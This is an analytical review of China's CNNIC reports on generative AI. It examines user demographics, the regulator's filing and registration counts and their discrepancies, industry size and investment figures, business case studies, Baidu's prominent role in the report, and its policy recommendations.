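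In the 57th Statistical Report, CNNIC writes that generative AI has begun to spread to older people, citing a rise of 4.9 percentage points in half a year in the share of users aged 40 and over, to 30.3%. Part of that rise is a reversal of the unusually high youth figure in June 2025. The over-40s were already about 27% of users in June 2024, on the estimates above. Among users aged 20 and over, their share rose more steadily, from 36% in June 2024 to 38% in June 2025 and 41% in December 2025. Usage among people aged 60 and over more than tripled in those 18 months, but the gap between them and people in their twenties doubled, from 35 percentage points to 71.

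## What the report says about registered services, companies and investment

Most of CNNIC's figures on the industry, unlike those on users, come from other organisations' records and announcements.

### How a service gets onto the list

The duty to file dates from August 2023, when the Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), issued by the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办), cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

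Within that group, Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which probably include most chatbots open to the public. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In the law-firm analysis *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023) call these the core requirements for such products. They also mention that two weeks before the measures took effect, a large app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services and told the developers that they lacked the permits required in China.

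广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, describes two procedures with similar names. For the algorithm filing, the provider submits a letter of commitment, a statement of how it meets its security responsibilities, its own assessment of the algorithm's security, and the information for publication. The model filing, which CNNIC counts, starts with the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national one. If the application succeeds, the national regulator publishes a filing number on its website. According to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), the public list also gives the model's name, the organisation that filed and its territory. The assessments concern security, so a filing number isn't evidence that a model writes or reasons well.

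Local regulators handle registration, which is for applications that call an already filed model directly, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). In its November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator 国家网信办 also tells providers to display the name and number of the model they use, prominently in the product or on its details page. English-language news often calls both filing and registration "registration". For example, CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million* (2025) reports that 302 services had completed registration, meaning filing.

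### Why 309 became 302

Wang and colleagues' figure of "over 190" services for July 2024 came from an official of the regulator, who gave it to Xinhua in August, according to Yicai Global (2024). For November, Wang and colleagues sorted the regulator's list by territory and counted 309 services. Beijing had 96, Shanghai 84 and Guangdong 36, together 70% of the total. Ten provincial-level regions had one each and eight had none. Another six services are listed under the commission that supervises state-owned companies rather than under a region.

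The regulator's own total for the end of December was lower, at 302 filings and 105 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). A running total shouldn't fall between November and December, so one count probably includes something the other doesn't.

The difference probably comes from Shanghai. 上海市科委, the city's science and technology commission, puts the number of models filed there at 60 in a review of 2024, 24 fewer than the 84 in CNNIC's table. CNNIC's next count also makes 84 look too high. By August 2025, according to 王 and colleagues, Beijing had 158 filed services, and Shanghai and Guangdong had 92 each. If the 84 were correct, Shanghai would have added only eight services since November, while Beijing added 62 and Guangdong 56.

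If Shanghai had 60 filings rather than 84, CNNIC's November total should have been 285 rather than 309. Another 17 filings, close to the 2024 monthly average of about 20, would then bring the total to 302 by the end of the year. The extra 24 may have been local registrations, though CNNIC hasn't explained the discrepancy. The correction would make little difference nationally, but it would cut Shanghai's share from 27% to 21%.

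The regulator's own figures also differ slightly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) cites the regulator's annual report for a total of 188 services in August 2024, while a regulator official announced that month that "over 190" were available for public use.

### The count since 2024

The list has grown very quickly since the 2024 report came out.

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
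|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| August 2025 | 538 | 263 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The March 2025 figure is from People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China’s AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025), the figures for the end of 2025 are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for June 2026 are from 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Filings have quadrupled since the end of 2024, and registrations have risen ninefold. In September and October 2026, local regulators registered 224 applications, while the national regulator completed 133 filings. Much of the recent growth is therefore in products that run on someone else's model.

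Beijing has kept its lead in filings, with 31% of the total in CNNIC's November 2024 table and 30% in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

These totals count filed services, not distinct models. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) reports that China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. Many models never need a filing because nobody offers them to the public. A company that adapts another developer's open model and runs it as its own public service would presumably have to file, so two services on the list could use much the same model. The list also includes new kinds of product, such as services that run on phones. 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counts seven of these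 among the filings of July and August 2026.

The list also does not measure use, since each service has one entry however many people use it. The regulator may keep closed services on the list, because the new filings it announced for each two-month period of 2026 add up exactly to the growth in its total, with no withdrawals subtracted.

### Companies and the size of the industry

Wang and colleagues took the figures of "over 4,500" companies and "nearly 600 billion yuan" from a Huanqiu article. Both figures cover the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, but they appear under a section heading about the *generative* AI industry, and Xinhua accordingly applied the 600 billion yuan to the country's generative AI industry.

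TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives some idea of how misleading that is. It reports figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT puts the whole industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024, with 309.9 billion for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for models and frameworks, and 566.5 billion for applications. Smartphones, computers and connected cars drove growth in applications. Models and frameworks were only about 3.5% of the total. Generative AI's share must be larger than that, since companies also sell applications and computing power for it, but CAICT's breakdown doesn't list it separately.

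The total for all AI is also uncertain. CNNIC's 56th Statistical Report put the industry at over 700 billion yuan in 2024, as People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported in July 2025. If "over 700 billion" is close to CNNIC's actual estimate, CNNIC and CAICT, which are under the same ministry, published totals at least 200 billion yuan apart within a few months. CAICT's growth rate of 24% also implies about 730 billion yuan for 2023, so by its measure "nearly 600 billion" was out of date before Wang and colleagues published it. People's Daily Online's figure of over 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 fits CAICT's series, with growth of more than 30% in a year, and shouldn't be read as growth from 600 billion.

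Company counts depend even more on the definition. CAICT's total reached 5,300 AI companies by September 2025, and People's Daily Online gives more than 6,000 in July 2026. Yet MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an official count of 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. The larger number presumably covers any new business with some connection to the technology, while the smaller ones cover established AI firms. Wang and colleagues also mix sources, taking their figure of 4,500 companies from an article but their 35.65% growth in the number of AI companies in the year to mid-2024 from the national centre for organisation codes.

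### Investment

CNNIC counted 504 AI investment deals worth 81.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2024. The count excludes stock market listings, delistings, share placements by listed companies, and companies' spending on their own research and data centres. Wang and colleagues cite a report that spending by three large Chinese internet companies rose by 117% in the first half of 2024, mainly for processors and infrastructure.

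This total also covers all of AI. Robotics accounted for 119 of the deals and 13.7% of the money. The category CNNIC calls AI's own applications received the most, 37.1 billion yuan, but CNNIC doesn't say how much of that went to generative AI.

Beijing received 43.6 billion yuan, or 53.7% of the investment, and Shanghai received 13.8%. Beijing's share is not surprising if, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) says, the city has about half of the country's AI companies and half of its core AI industry by value. A few very large deals could also change the share substantially, but CNNIC doesn't list the deals.

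Later editions do the same. The full-year 2025 figures below are calculated from percentages in the 2026 edition, as reported by China Central Television.

| Period | Deals | Amount, billion yuan | Amount per month, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2024 | 504 | 81.2 | 9.0 |
| January–April 2025 | 362 | 40.4 | 10.1 |
| All of 2025 | about 1,609 | about 137.4 | 11.5 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,255 | 250.1 | 41.7 |

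Monthly investment changed little until the end of 2025 and then more than tripled. Better coverage of small deals might explain part of the rise in their number, but it could hardly explain such a large increase in the amount invested.

Beijing's share seems to have dropped to 38.2% in early 2025, but that figure doesn't match the reported total. 王 and colleagues report 9.56 billion yuan for Beijing, which is only 23.7% of their total of 40.39 billion. All their regional percentages instead fit a total of about 25 billion yuan, perhaps because CNNIC could locate only some of the deals. Whatever the reason, the 53.7% and 38.2% figures can't safely be compared.

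### How businesses used the technology

Wang and colleagues argue that companies adopted generative AI first at the two ends of the production chain, in research and in services such as marketing and customer support. Manufacturing and supply chains came later, because the technology was harder to fit into existing processes and the data were often poor. This is plausible, but they cite no survey of Chinese companies to support it. In the chapter's only business survey, which asked managers in 16 countries about their expectations, 79% thought generative AI would substantially change their organisation and industry within three years.

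Later figures are compatible with the argument. *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元* (刘, 2025) reports CAICT figures showing that production and manufacturing accounted for 19.9% of large-model use cases in 2024 and 25.9% in 2025. These are shares of collected cases, not of companies. According to China Central Television, more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI of some kind by June 2026, including older techniques such as image recognition.

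Most of the chapter's evidence is individual cases, and the one with the most numbers is about traffic lights in Guiyang. The city's traffic police and Baidu's cloud business installed adaptive signals at 31 junctions. The system uses police and internet data to predict traffic over the next five minutes, with a stated accuracy above 80%, and adjusts how long the lights last. Average delay per vehicle on working days fell by 15%, the all-day congestion index fell from 1.7 to 1.58, and the morning peak became 30 minutes shorter.

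The box gives no dates for the comparison and no results from similar junctions without the system. Guiyang had already taken other measures against congestion, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the signals. A bigger problem is that generative AI may not have contributed at all. After giving the results, Wang and colleagues write that the police will *in future* use Baidu's large traffic model. The case is better evidence for adaptive traffic signals than for generative AI, the subject of the chapter.

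Other cases have similar gaps. The report says a chemical company's assistant made searches for particular molecules more than five times as efficient, and a chatbot for the carmaker BYD raised the conversion rate of sales leads by 119%. It doesn't give a starting level for either improvement or explain how either was measured.

### Baidu's part in the report

Six of the eight case boxes feature Baidu or its products: document writing, the Guiyang signals, the chemical company, a gas company in Shenzhen, self-driving taxis, and agents. The main Chinese example in the taxi box is Baidu's Luobo Kuaipao, but the text never mentions who owns it. The other two boxes cover a farming model from China Agricultural University and an astronomy model built on Alibaba's technology.

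Wang and colleagues thank Baidu's research centre for material on "technical and other related content", which could include the cases. Nothing in the report suggests that Baidu was involved in the survey, which found that Baidu's Ernie Bot was the most widely used of the five charted products.

The recommendations deserve more caution because two of them would help Baidu, which sells cloud services and runs self-driving taxis. One would ease market entry for self-driving vehicles. The other would have state-owned companies lead a move to public cloud services, where a provider runs the model on shared infrastructure. The overlap doesn't prove that Baidu influenced the advice, since some of its competitors are in the same businesses and there are ordinary policy arguments for both ideas. But readers learn of the connection only from the acknowledgement, which comes after the recommendations.

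Wang and colleagues' case for public cloud is also one-sided. They describe the belief that only a private installation is safe as a traditional notion, and compare custom-built systems to handicraft workshops. They cite no comparison of costs or security breaches. A year later, 王 and colleagues praised an office software company for offering private installations that protect data better and leave customers in control of their systems.

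On self-driving cars, the taxi box compares 0.21 accidents per million miles for Tesla's system in 2023 with 1.49 for American traffic in general. Tesla's system still needed a human to supervise it, so the lower figure reflects the person and the system together. It is little evidence of how safe a car would be without a driver.

### Five difficulties and the advice on each

The final chapter pairs each difficulty with a set of recommendations.

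| Difficulty | What stands in the way | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Export controls on advanced chips; weaker domestic chips; capacity concentrated in the east and in large firms | Subsidies and tax relief for chipmakers; better management of clusters that mix chips |
| Data | Incomplete and badly labelled Chinese datasets; companies unwilling to share | A national platform for public data; shared specialist datasets; privacy technology |
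| Applications | Slow progress in advanced uses; doubts about security; little experience | Easier entry for self-driving cars; public cloud; showcase projects |
| Skills | Demand for staff growing faster than universities can adapt | Practical degree courses; AI lessons in schools; recruitment abroad |
| Safety and ethics | False output, copyright disputes, misuse | Updated rules; research on safety and transparency; public education |

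The section on computing power cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that China needs better ways to run large clusters as well as more chips. China Central Television has since reported that the country's computing power for AI reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), up 177% in a year, and that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips had gone into service. These totals don't show whether smaller companies and inland provinces can get enough computing power, which was the other complaint.

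Wang and colleagues write that technical improvements had clearly reduced "hallucinations" (plausible but incorrect statements) over the previous two years, but they aren't optimistic that technology alone can eliminate them. They therefore want the public to learn to use the products safely, and they want research that would make a model's decisions easier to inspect.

Copyright gets much less attention. Wang and colleagues warn that disputes can arise from the works used to train a model and from its output, and that the arts have already seen many cases. They don't describe any of these cases, and none of their recommendations deals with copyright directly. They also don't say in the chapter whether a developer needs permission to train a model on a novel, or who owns the output.

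Their examples of misuse are rumours, fraud, and students who copy homework or generate essays. The government has since acted on all three. A 2025 guide for schools, which 王 and colleagues summarise, forbids pupils to hand in AI output directly as homework or exam answers. Other rules require both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. According to 吕 and 叶 in *7亿用户之后* (2026), a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts by September 2026, and police handled over 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of that year. These numbers depend on how hard the authorities looked, so they can't show whether misuse has become more or less common.
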